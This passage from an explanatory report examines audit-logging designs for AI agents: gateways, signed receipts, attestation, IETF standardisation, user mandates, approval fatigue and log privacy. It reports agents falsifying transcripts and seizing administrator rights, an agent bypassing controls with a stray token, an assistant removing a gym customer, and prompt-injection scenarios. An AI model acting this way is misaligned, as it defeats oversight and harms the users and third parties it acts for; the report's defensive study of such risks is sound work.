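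It is unclear how much of this a company must do. Kühlewind and Birkholz let it choose whether to use transparency logging in one place, but elsewhere they make registering records part of the auditing service's job and say that accountability requires that service to be independent. They also describe a cheaper arrangement in which each agent keeps its own store and sends copies to the store of any agent it deals with. If Maria's employer and the storage company both did this, neither could later change its copy undetected, but two stores run by the same company would add little protection.

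The architecture serves people who investigate afterwards. Using the records to stop an agent in the middle of a job is outside its scope.

### Who writes the record

An agent has the most information about why it made a call, but it is also the party under investigation. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had found ways to make a transcript show a false command. A service such as AWS is a more reliable source on what happened but can seldom identify who asked for it. A gateway between the agent and the service receives the credentials and the call together, and can hold the call back until the record is safely stored. Most of the newer designs therefore use a gateway, or something like it, to keep the record.

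Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* describes commercial additions to a gateway for model, tool and API traffic, planned for general release by the end of September 2026. The gateway obtains a credential through an ID-JAG grant that names both the person and the agent. It uses the company's policy engine to decide whether to permit a call, and records the decision with the policy behind it. Fingerprints of the log entries go into a transparency log, and a separately controlled witness checks that fingerprints are only added, never changed or removed.

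Two of the gateway's features would have helped Maria's company. It records refused calls as well as permitted ones, so an investigator could see whether run 7 had tried other backups first. It can also sit between an MCP server and the service behind it, where the names of the user and the agent are often lost. The audit record is separate from the traces and is not sampled. These claims come from the vendor, Traefik, which gives no performance figures and relies on the application's own records to show the business outcome.

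Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, likewise has the record signed by an enforcement point that runs beside the agent, and not by the agent itself. Sahu's "receipt" is a signed record of an action, unlike a SCITT receipt, which proves that an entry is in a log. For the deletion, it might be:

```
{
  "step_id": "step-0042",
  "action_id": "backup.delete",
  "params": {
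    "backup": "snap-05f4example",
    "trace": "tr-4471"
  },
  "success": true,
  "ts_ms": 1789352004000,
  "actor": { "agent": "cleanup-agent/run-7", "user": "maria" },
  "prev_hash": "5c1e...",
  "public_key": "8a70...",
  "signature": "d93b..."
}
```

Each receipt contains a hash of the one before it. Sahu hashes the previous line exactly as it arrived, including its signature. Most formats instead define a standard version of the JSON to hash, because programs can write the same data with different spacing or field order, which changes the hash. If two programs produce that standard version differently, they may report tampering that never happened. Anyone can check Sahu's links offline, although checking the signatures still requires the standard version.

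A company can add fields to a receipt, and Sahu suggests using them for correlation identifiers. The signature doesn't cover these extra fields. Only the next receipt's hash protects them, so any in the newest receipt are unprotected. Because the trace identifier connects the deletion to Maria, it is safer in `params`, as above, where the signature covers it. The `actor` field is optional and contains only what the signer claims, unless the company ties it to a separate identity system.

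In Sahu's test data, changing "alice" to "mallory" in the first of two receipts invalidates that receipt's signature and breaks the link from the second receipt. The draft reports no timings. It describes four programs for checking receipts as independent, but they appear to be parts or modes of one vendor's Mac software, so their agreement is weak evidence that developers outside that vendor could implement the format.

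Sahu surveys seven rival drafts with the same idea. Farley makes the chain of hashes optional, and Marques requires it in a version for regulated companies. Msebenzi and Sharif also chain their records. Toraman and Mih define richer records that a company submits to a SCITT log but can still check offline, while Emirdag combines numbered, chained records with an independent custodian for the log. Sahu takes this convergence as evidence of a real need. That seems right, but it leaves an auditor with eight formats for recording one deletion. Sahu offers the receipts as a possible format for Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture. The receipts would fit action records fairly well, but Sahu defines no signed fields for a delegation or a parent record.

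### Before or after the action

An entry made before the call shows what the gateway allowed, and one made afterwards can show what happened. If the gateway makes the call first and crashes before writing the entry, the action goes unrecorded. If it writes the entry first and crashes before making the call, the log contains an action that never took place. This is usually less harmful because the service's own log can correct it.

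*Bounded Agents* takes the first approach. A gateway checks six conditions before it allows a call, including the actor's identity, the scope, any required approval, and whether the evidence store is available. If the store is unavailable, the gateway refuses the call. Otherwise, it records the action, parties, scope, policy version and decision before forwarding an allowed call.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, want the outcome in the same entry, so their recorder can complete it only after the call. It has eight parts:

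1. the call that the model proposed, which they name "intent";
2. the policy check and its result;
3. any human approval;
4. the command that actually ran;
5. the effects;
6. the sources the agent had read, and whether it was working in a test or production environment;
7. the versions of the software;
8. the agent that delegated the task.

The sixth part would have helped Maria's investigator, because nothing in the CloudTrail event showed that the backup belonged to production. The first part's name is misleading in her case, because it would hold run 7's proposed deletion and not what Maria wanted. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning, which differs between providers and may be private or restricted by contract.

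| Proposal | Who writes the record? | When? | Where is the user's request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Each party, with a separate auditing service to sign | As events occur | In an interaction record |
| Sahu | An enforcement point beside the agent | After the attempt, since it includes success or failure | No field of its own |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | After the call, since it includes the effects | No field of its own |
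| *Bounded Agents* | A gateway | Before the call | In a task description fixed at the start of the session |
| Help Net Security, on Traefik | A gateway | The decision precedes the call | In the prompts, if the gateway logs model traffic |

A gateway that makes both entries, like the one described earlier, avoids the choice.

### What recording costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a prototype of about 1,500 lines on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. A program generated artificial workloads of up to 10,000 tool calls of eight kinds, about 15% of them simultaneous. They measured five versions of the recorder, each with one more feature than the last, over 30 runs. With 10,000 calls, the results were:

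| Version | Median time per event | Time that 99% of events stayed under | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| With the eight-part format | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With signed anchors | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

The second version is faster than the first because it uses a compact binary encoding instead of JSON. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that the full system adds 48 µs and 512 bytes per event, but these are its totals. Compared with plain logging, it adds about 27 µs and 240 bytes. Either time is trivial compared with that of a call to a cloud service. The slowest events take 30 ms and occur when the recorder closes a batch of 100 and signs its fingerprint. On 38 events from five real coding jobs, the extra time was about 14 µs.

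An *anchor* is a copy of a log's latest fingerprint in a place that the operator does not control. Bindschaedler and colleagues put anchors on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. They argue that this suits disputes between two companies that had not agreed on a witness beforehand. From 100 transactions on a test network, they estimated that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a secondary network or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. These estimates depend on assumed fees and currency prices.

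If an agent takes one action a second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of history without an outside copy. The coding agent in the PocketOS incident needed only nine seconds, so someone who seized the machine right afterwards might have been able to rewrite the record of all of it. Batches of ten would shorten the gap to ten seconds, at about $23 per 100,000 events. The anchor proves only that a log existed, so the company must still keep the events and be willing to hand them over.

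To test tamper detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted or reordered events at ten places in a log. The hash chain alone missed edits and deletions of the final event, but the Merkle trees caught those too. Only the anchored version detected a second, conflicting history. These results follow from how the structures work, so they mainly confirm that the program has no obvious errors.

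The researchers also planted failures in artificial logs and searched for them. A text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the proper field returned just that one. An investigator would much rather have the fields, but the researchers designed both the failures and the searches, and they compared their format with plain text, not with an established logging product.

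The evaluation of *Bounded Agents* is larger, with 3,154 test cases, but it measures how well the gateway blocks attacks. In the most demanding part, the test program inserted an attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Across 609 task-attack pairings, no attempt to send data out succeeded with the gateway, compared with 75% to 100% without it. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attempts to manipulate records or settings fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

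In a second benchmark, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of attacks that needed only one permitted action worked. The gateway prevents theft by using a list of pairs of actions that an agent may not combine. Removing one pair from that list let 39.9% of the theft attempts through.

This protection made the agents less useful. Over 949 pairings, the share of users' tasks they completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person answered approval requests, and by 13.9 points when nobody did.

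The gateway's checks took a median of 0.05 ms on an otherwise idle laptop, and 99% took under 0.24 ms. These figures exclude network time and the time to write to the evidence store. The write time matters more here because the design makes each action wait for the write, which is the main delay that recording adds. If the store is on another machine, the write would probably take much longer than the checks.

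### When a record is complete

*Bounded Agents* claims that its audit trail is complete because "no executed action lacks evidence". This is the strongest completeness claim made for any of the designs. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not attempt completeness, and Sahu warns that a valid chain of receipts never justifies saying that the log shows everything an agent did.

The claim follows because the gateway writes the evidence before forwarding an action and refuses the action if the write fails. Every forwarded action must therefore have an entry. This reasoning is sound if several conditions hold.

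Every action has to pass through the gateway. The paper assumes this when it describes the gateway as the only route to the services behind it, but none of its tests check it. An old access key, like the stray token at PocketOS, would let run 7 bypass the gateway.

The paper also relies on the assumption that attackers cannot reach the gateway or the store. This is a demanding assumption for capable agents, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the system that held their message board. The paper recommends an outside anchor to protect the newest entries.

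The formal condition has a smaller gap. It requires the store to be reachable, but not to confirm that it has saved the entry. Elsewhere the paper does require the gateway to commit the evidence before the action, and anyone who implements the design should follow that stricter wording. The gateway behaved as intended in tests with an unavailable store and with one that failed during a session.

Even when all the conditions hold, the entry records the gateway's decision but not its effect. Maria's investigator could learn from it that the gateway allowed run 7 to delete the backup, but only AWS could confirm that the deletion happened. It would be more accurate, and still valuable, to claim that every action that passed through this gateway has an entry.

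### What remote attestation adds to a signature

Suppose an engineer changes the gateway's program so that it skips the entry for certain deletions. The gateway still has its key, so its remaining entries have valid signatures. *Remote attestation* is a way to detect the change, by giving an outsider evidence of which software was running. In outline:

1. Protected hardware in the gateway's machine computes hashes of the software as it loads.
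2. The hardware signs the hashes with a key that the software cannot read. It includes a fresh random number from the checker, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. A *verifier* compares the hashes with those of approved versions, and checks the manufacturer's statement that the hardware is genuine.
4. The verifier issues a signed result, which an audit record can include or refer to.

Kühlewind and Birkholz adopt the vocabulary of Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS), the IETF's architecture for remote attestation. In their design, a record can carry the hardware's evidence, the verifier's result or a reference to either, or it can state that there is no such evidence. They also use "attestation" for a much weaker case, in which an agent signs a statement about itself. An auditor should therefore check which kind of attestation a record has.

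Bindschaedler and colleagues discuss attestation of the gateway as future work that would help outsiders check whether the record is complete. An outsider now has to trust that the operator did not switch off the recording. With attestation, the outsider could check that the gateway ran a published version of the program that always records. A stolen attestation key or a channel outside the protected hardware would still defeat the check.

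Attesting the gateway would also miss an agent that used the old access key to go around it, because the gateway's software would be unchanged. The company has to prevent anything other than the gateway from deleting backups, for example by having the authorization server give deletion tokens only to a program that has passed attestation, and by removing every older credential. Attesting the agent itself is less informative. It could show that run 7 used an approved model with approved settings, but an approved model can still misread an instruction.

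### The proposed working group at the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz want the IETF to form a working group called AUDIT. The usual first step is a *BoF* ("birds of a feather"), a trial session where participants discuss whether a group is needed. In May, they and Pam Dingle of Microsoft requested one in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). They expected about 100 people to attend.

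The proposed charter covered an architecture, standard formats for the records, extensions to existing protocols, and advice on running such a system. It excluded auditing policies and compliance rules. For instance, the group would define how to record an approval but let others decide when a company needs one.

Within days, Thomas Fossati objected that the proposal had "quite a lot of overlap" with at least four existing groups: WIMSE, OAuth, SCITT and RATS. He considered this both good and bad, and suggested showing them the proposal. Birkholz (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, forwarded the charter to the RATS group the same day and explained that it would use that group's work. In a message signed Mirja and Henk, the two proposers told the OAuth group that their work would probably depend on its work on authorization and delegation. They answer the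 objection more fully in their draft, where they say AUDIT would combine what the other groups have built instead of redefining it.

The session request supports that answer. Its only entirely new item is a data model for the records. The rest is rules for applying SCITT and RATS to agents, plus extensions to HTTP and possibly to OAuth tokens. None of the four groups is responsible for connecting a user's request to an action in someone else's system, so there does seem to be work for a new group.

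The reply deals with duplication better than with delay, because the architecture relies on transaction tokens, ID-JAG and several WIMSE drafts, which other groups were still changing. Adding a new claim to access tokens would also need the cooperation of the people who maintain OAuth.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026, and the request's public history includes no reason. The IETF then gave AUDIT a 90-minute session at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of proposed solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter. Speakers were to present three use cases: an individual user, a company setting up cloud services (the closest to Maria's case), and the auditing of spoken and written conversations.

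The agenda's list of related work no longer included WIMSE and HTTP, which had been on the May list. The only addition was AGENTPROTO, a proposed group on communication between agents that had held its own trial session in July, according to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

A trial session cannot create a working group by itself, because the IESG has to approve a charter. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture was an individual draft with no formal standing when the November meeting began, and a company that adopts its field names today will probably have to change them.

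### Extending identity standards or replacing them

NIST approached the same problem through agent identity. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) and invited comments until 2 April. The centre was considering a demonstration with commercial products, followed by a practical guide.

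Two of the paper's questions concern records. The first is how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a verifiable, tamper-proof way. The second is how to achieve *non-repudiation*, meaning that nobody can credibly deny an action later, while tying the action to a person's authorization. One possible subject for the project is tracking where a user's prompts came from, which could add Maria's sentence to the record.

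Booth and colleagues list six standards that do not match these questions very well: MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect for sign-in, SPIFFE for identifying programs, SCIM for creating and removing accounts, and NGAC for access rules. All six help establish who an agent is or what it may do, but none protects a log from later changes. Booth and colleagues invite suggestions for other standards. A demonstration limited to these six could record agents' identities reliably in a log that its operator can still edit.

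NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces that a summary of the comments is available and that the centre now takes feedback continuously. Its title uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI". NIST's *Back to the Future*, by two of the concept paper's authors, draws on the comments and argues for extending what exists. It describes the worst habits in current deployments as old ones, such as shared passwords, keys that never expire and overly broad access. Companies can already give agents their own identities and short-lived, narrow tokens. The paper reports that businesses and identity vendors agree on treating agents as separate parties, but it considers consumer agents harder, because a shop may be unable to tell an agent from the customer whose password it uses.

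Readers disagreed in the public comments under that post, which are separate from the formal submissions. One reader, from the company Hushmesh, argued that an agent inherits the weaknesses of its operator, including the operator's staff, machines and handling of keys. When agents from several organisations work together, everyone who relies on the result must trust every operator. The reader concluded that identity systems need a new foundation, in which cryptographic identifiers link agents, people, authority and actions so that others can check them. Another reader wrote that identity management cannot simply be extended to agents, because permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does there.

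The second argument accurately describes the gap between permission and mandate, but it is a poor reason to replace the standards. A new kind of identifier would not have stopped backup-cleaner from deleting a production backup that its rules allowed it to delete. Hushmesh sells an alternative to the standards, but its argument is stronger. When the storage company accepts a signed statement about Maria from her employer's login service, it has to trust the employer's staff and machines. Attestation and independently witnessed logs reduce the need for that trust without a new identity system, though each adds another party whose keys and software somebody must check.

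NIST's project would not initially test this point, because Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside an enterprise, where one organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources to possible later work.

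## When an action is permitted but was not asked for

Suppose run 7 had presented a valid token, t-41, that named Maria and both runs. The token's scope was "backups:delete", and the rules for backup-cleaner allowed it to delete any backup in the account. CloudTrail logged the call with the correct backup identifier, the hourly digest matched, and the company's own log had a valid inclusion proof. An auditor could confirm all of this even though the production backup was gone, because none of these checks compares the deletion with what Maria asked for.

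### Four combinations

Permission and mandate can each be present without the other, so there are four cases:

| | Maria asked for it | Maria did not ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | Run 7 deletes a test backup from last year | Run 7 deletes the production backup |
| **Not permitted** | Run 7 tries to delete a test backup from last year that a colleague has locked, and AWS refuses | Run 7 tries to delete the finance department's backups, and AWS refuses |

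The cloud log records a successful deletion for both cases in the top row and an error for both in the bottom row, so it separates the rows but not the columns. Refused calls still deserve attention, because an agent that tries something nobody asked for may find another way to do it. For example, the attempt to delete the finance backups would succeed if the agent found a stray token like the one at PocketOS.

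Some real actions don't fit the table well. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The booking system evidently accepted both changes, so its access rules may have permitted them even though the gym's policy did not. The user had asked for the result but had not explicitly approved removing anyone to get it.

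### The confused deputy

A program can also do exactly what someone asked when that person had no right to ask for it. *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example, which Hardy calls a "nearly true story", from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler there, which translated code into a form the computer could run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. It also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it a licence to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had that licence.

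Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. The licence was meant for writing statistics and the user's own rights for writing debugging output, but the compiler could not tell the operating system which it was using. Tymshare first added a command for choosing between them, but some programs needed more than two kinds of authority, and each new rule made the system more complicated.

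Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a file and authorize their holder to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

Run 7 is in the same position as the compiler when it carries out Maria's request with backup-cleaner's permissions. If Maria isn't allowed to delete production backups, a service that checks only the role's permissions will still let her delete them through an agent. The service could prevent this by checking Maria's permissions too, which is possible with a delegation token because it names her. With capabilities, run 3 could give run 7 references to twelve test backups, and run 7 would be unable to delete any others.

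An engineer at a small company may well be allowed to delete production backups. If Maria is, and run 3 puts the wrong backup on the list, neither remedy helps, because the agent has misunderstood the job and nobody has borrowed authority they lacked.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a modern version of Hardy's problem. In its invented scenario, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is outside the privileged IT group. Because the agent did what it was asked, a log of requests would look normal unless it also recorded whether the insider was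 entitled to make them.

### Instructions hidden in data

An attacker may not need an account, because a language model receives its instructions and the data it is working on as text in the same input, and it can mistake one for the other. Placing instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will later read is called *indirect prompt injection*.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of 89 sources, treats this as a form of the confused deputy problem. In its example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it uses the user's authority to carry out a stranger's request. The same could happen to Maria if somebody wrote in a production backup's description that it was obsolete and should be removed along with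 the test copies.

Filters that look for malicious text reduce the risk, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until it gets through. The survey recommends deciding whether to allow an action based on the user's task and where the request came from. Reading the calendar is part of the task, but reading salary records and sending email are not, and the request for both came from an untrusted invitation. A control program can refuse both actions without recognising the text in the invitation as an attack.

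The control program needs access to this information. A gateway in front of the email service receives a valid token and an outside address. Unless the agent platform also sends it information about where the request came from, the gateway can only refuse all outside email or let this message through. A gateway in front of Maria's backups would have the same limitation.

### Logs that appear legitimate

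In another scenario from the joint guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then exploits the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. Because a trusted agent carries out these actions, the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

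The scenario is invented, but it follows from how the logs work. Each entry correctly records that the procurement agent approved a payment. Monitoring software that checks for unfamiliar identities or unusual behaviour has little to flag, because approving payments is the agent's job.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists the context that a log needs. Applied to Maria's case, it would include:

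- the task or instruction behind the call, including Maria's own sentence;
- the delegation chain, scope, expiry and token claims;
- the inputs to the tool, such as the backup's identifier;
- the outputs of earlier tools, such as the list of backups that run 3 received;
- the state of the delegation chain when run 7 made the call;
- the policy decision, with the rule that applied and any approval;
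- the causal links between these items.

The tool outputs and causal links are the least familiar items on the list but would help most in explaining the mistake. If run 3 received a list that labelled the production backup "test", neither run misread anything. If a backup's description contained an instruction to delete it, the investigator should look for whoever wrote the description. According to the survey, causal links also take the most resources to record and search.

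Even this log would contain Maria's request only in the form in which somebody captured it. There are four main ways to do that.

### Keeping the prompt

The simplest option is to log what Maria typed before any agent starts work. This takes no effort on her part and gives good evidence of what the platform received under her login.

It leaves all the interpretation until later. On 14 September 2026, "last year's test backups" could mean those from 2025 or those from the previous twelve months. "Test backup" could mean a backup of the test system or a copy of the production database made for a test. Maria may not have thought about either question. Her earlier messages might settle them, so the platform should keep the whole conversation, along with any standing instructions from the company.

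An investigator can't settle the meaning by giving the agent the same prompt again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors point out that identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model or changes in its surroundings. If a second run deletes only test backups, that shows the prompt could lead to the right result, but not that run 3 passed the request on correctly the first time.

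### A structured purpose in the token

The company can also put the purpose in the token, using structured authorization details like those shown earlier for the environment and dates. The signature proves which limits the server attached, but not that Maria saw or agreed to them.

The survey identifies a circularity in using a language model, the obvious choice, to turn her sentence into those limits. The model whose authority is in question would write the rules that limit it. An attacker who has planted instructions in the model's input could get it to request wider limits and then act within them. The service would not detect the attack, because the action would match the stated purpose.

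Prepared templates avoid most of this. The company could define a job called "delete test backups by year", with the year as its only blank, and write the access rules for that job in advance. The agent would choose the template and fill in "2025". It could still choose the wrong template or year, but it could not widen the template to include production backups. Maria would be somewhat more limited in what she can ask for. She would also have to check the year if the company wants evidence that she agreed to it.

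### A signed mandate

Payment systems go further by having the user sign the limits. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's specification for purchases by AI agents, defines a "mandate" as a signed document. A mandate is evidence of what the user asked for, but it can differ from the actual request.

When the user is present, the process works roughly like this:

1. The merchant signs a description of the proposed purchase.
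2. The shopping agent prepares one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment, both tied to that description by a hash.
3. A *trusted surface*, a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model, shows them to the user for approval and signature.
4. The payment companies check the payment mandate, and the merchant checks that the purchase matches its own description.
5. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

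A user who will be away signs *open* mandates in advance. These contain constraints, such as a price limit, and the agent's public key. The agent later signs *closed* mandates for a particular purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the open ones. AP2 requires deterministic code for these checks, so the decision does not depend on a language model's reading of the request. AP2's introductory documentation uses the terms "Cart Mandate" for approval of exact items and "Intent Mandate" for conditions set in advance.

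A similar open mandate for Maria's request might be (with invented fields):

```
{
  "user": "maria",
  "agent_key": "7f21...",
  "expires": "2026-09-14T02:28:00Z",
  "constraints": {
    "action": "delete",
    "environment": "test",
    "created_from": "2025-01-01",
    "created_to": "2025-12-31",
    "maximum": 12
  },
  "signature": "c04e..."
}
```

Run 7 would sign a closed mandate for each backup. Before calling AWS, a gateway would check that mandate against these constraints and the company's inventory. The gateway would block deletion of the production backup because the environment does not match. It would also have to count the deletions.

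This gives stronger evidence than a purpose in a token, because Maria's signature covers the limits. But the survey distinguishes proof that a key signed something from proof that a person intended the consequences. Only the first can be reliably obtained, and more cryptography won't provide the second. If run 3 filled in "production" and Maria signed without reading, the signature would be genuine but wouldn't prove that she meant to allow changes to production.

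An early version of AP2 set out two problems, which were how to prove that a user authorized a particular purchase and how a merchant can know that the agent's request reflects the user's intent. The current specification solves the first well. For the second, it can show that the purchase meets the constraints, but it doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants before writing those constraints. It also doesn't cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, as happened between run 3 and run 7. An auditor should also check who signed, because AP2 lets verifiers rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of a credential held by the user.

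Maria would have to read and sign the form, and her company would have to provide a trusted screen and manage the keys. Shops already have some of this, since a purchase comes with a price, a list of items and a merchant who describes them, but few companies describe their backups as carefully.

### Approving each action

The last method is to ask Maria before every deletion. If the screen shows the backup's identifier and whether it belongs to production, there is little doubt about what she approved. The survey recommends showing the action, the service, the exact inputs, the kind of data and any sources that influenced the request, with options to allow, narrow or refuse the request.

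The record also has to show that a person gave the approval. According to Biometric Update, Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face verification, argues that a password or passkey (a login key stored on a device) cannot show whether a human or an agent used it. iProov has released open-source software that ties approval of a particular action to a live face. A face scan could be reasonable before deleting a production database, but few people would accept one for every test backup.

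Frequent permission requests lead to the reflexive approvals that South warns about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

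A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the blog of Hyrax, a software vendor relaying Anthropic's results, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 937 (89%). The human testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what an approval is worth as evidence. If people approve about 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, then

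$$\frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{safe})} \approx \frac{0.864}{0.97} \approx 0.89.$$

Learning that somebody approved a command would therefore lower the odds that it was dangerous by only about 11%. The exact figure is unreliable because the calculation mixes testers with ordinary users, but an approval late in a long session is clearly weak evidence that anyone considered the action.

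Anthropic responded by making automated review the default for most of its subscription plans. It reports that this matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic sells the product, and longer uninterrupted runs are part of its appeal, but the difference in the test is large. However, automated review makes the audit record worse in one respect, because an entry reading "approved by classifier" shows that software considered the command acceptable but doesn't show whether Maria wanted it.

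It may be better to ask people for approval less often, and to ask about larger decisions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully. Another explanation is that plans need changing more often than single commands do. Either way, Maria is more likely to notice one production backup in a list of thirteen than in the thirteenth prompt of the night. She could approve the list once, and the gateway could refuse anything not on it.

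The company should decide in advance which actions need approval. The joint guidance assigns that decision to system designers or operators, never to the agent, and recommends human approval for deleting critical records. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it, which would have stopped the insider in the firewall scenario.

### Whether a machine can check the mandate

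Supporters of signed mandates can argue that the problem is largely one of format. Once the limits are precise, a program can check every call against them and an outsider can repeat the check. The gym case partly supports this. Listing what an agent may do is safer than trying to list everything it must not do, because few users would think to write "do not remove other customers". A mandate that allowed only new bookings would have excluded the removal without anyone foreseeing it.

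The opposing argument is that precise limits are only a substitute for what the user wanted. Let $P$ be the set of actions the system permits, $C$ the set that meets the signed constraints, and $M$ the set that Maria would actually want. A gateway that checks the constraints allows $P \cap C$. Two kinds of error remain:

$$(P \cap C) \setminus M \quad \text{and} \quad M \setminus (P \cap C).$$

The first set contains actions that pass every check but are unwanted, such as deleting a test backup from 2025 that a colleague still needs. The second contains useful actions that the gateway blocks. A program can decide whether a deletion belongs to $C$, but it can't check $C$ itself against $M$ because it has no definition of $M$.

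The gap is wider for open-ended requests. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, with a limit of $1,500. A payment service can check that a fare of $847 is below the limit, but not that it was the cheapest available. If Maria had asked an agent to "tidy up our backups", nobody could have written useful constraints before the agent had looked at the backups.

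The survey considers having the system propose limits that the user can narrow or reject, as well as templates and formal methods for translating ordinary language into rules. It concludes that none of these yet produces limits that are both simple enough for a non-expert to check and precise enough for a machine to enforce.

For deletions, the first position seems right about the final step. Once Maria has approved a list of named backups, the gateway can allow or refuse each call without a model interpreting anything. The second position is right about how the list is made, because someone has to decide which backups are no longer needed. If the request is vague, the agent can look first, propose a list and ask about doubtful cases. The record should then include its questions and Maria's answers, since they may be the only evidence of what she meant.

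## Privacy, retention and access to the record

A log with Maria's request, her answers to the agent's questions and every call that followed is good evidence about a lost backup. It is also a detailed account of how Maria works. This request is harmless, but the same log format would hold a request to find a doctor or a new job. An investigator can join the two records to trace a deletion back to her request, and so can anyone else who can read both.

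### What a shared identifier reveals

In December 2026, Flanagan compared visiting several airline websites, which reveals an interest in flying, with sending an agent to find a flight, which may reveal a medical condition, a price limit, and a job interview that the user's employer must not find out about. No party to the booking needs all of that, but services that can link an agent's calls to one another and to its user could piece it together.

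Companies already track people across websites and draw conclusions about them. Flanagan worries that agent identifiers will make this easier and reveal more, including what a person was trying to do and which decisions they left to software. A service can learn that its visitor is an agent without learning whose agent it is, but the information exchanged to establish trust in the agent may identify the user. She is concerned about who can combine the records rather than about the records themselves, and considers liability perhaps the best reason to identify an agent.

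Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their design creates this risk, because a single identifier, such as tr-4471 in Maria's case, accompanies a job everywhere. If her agents also used a mail provider and a calendar, those companies and the storage company could join their logs on that identifier, just as an investigator would. Even a single outside service learns the rough size of the job, the names or pseudonyms of the earlier actors, and how the steps fit together. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that people already use ordinary software traces to profile accounts and to scout systems before an attack.

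Removing the shared identifier gives only limited protection. On a quiet night, when backup-cleaner makes one deletion an hour, a snoop with both logs can match their entries by time as easily as an investigator can. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that anonymised records have been fairly safe mainly because identifying people in them took expertise and a lot of manual work. An agent that combines scattered clues with public information could remove that obstacle. Companies therefore also need to limit who can read the records and how long they keep them.

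### Erasing content from an append-only log

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right in many situations to have their personal data erased. One exception covers data that a company needs for a legal claim, so Maria could not necessarily force her employer to delete evidence during a dispute. That exception no longer applies once the dispute is over, but an append-only log still holds the entry.

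If the company removes "maria" from an old CloudTrail log file, the check against the digest files fails just as it would after tampering. It would be better to put a random staff reference in the source identity and keep the list that matches references to names elsewhere.

The usual solution for a company's own log is to keep the content out of it:

1. The platform takes Maria's request $m$ and generates a random 64-byte value $s$, called a *salt*.
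2. It computes $d = H(s \,\|\, m)$.
3. It enters $d$ in the log, and stores $m$ and $s$ in an ordinary database.
4. If an auditor needs the request, the company hands over $m$ and $s$. The auditor recomputes $d$ and checks that it is in the log.
5. To erase the request, the company deletes $m$ and $s$ along with every copy, including those in its backups.

The log still contains $d$ after the last step, so all its proofs remain valid. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future specifications to allow log entries that contain only a hash, and they recommend the same for tool outputs.

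Without the salt, deleting the text may achieve nothing. Suppose the company logs a plain hash of an employee number, a date and one of its job templates. With 500 employees, 365 dates and 20 templates, there are

$$500 \times 365 \times 20 = 3{,}650{,}000$$

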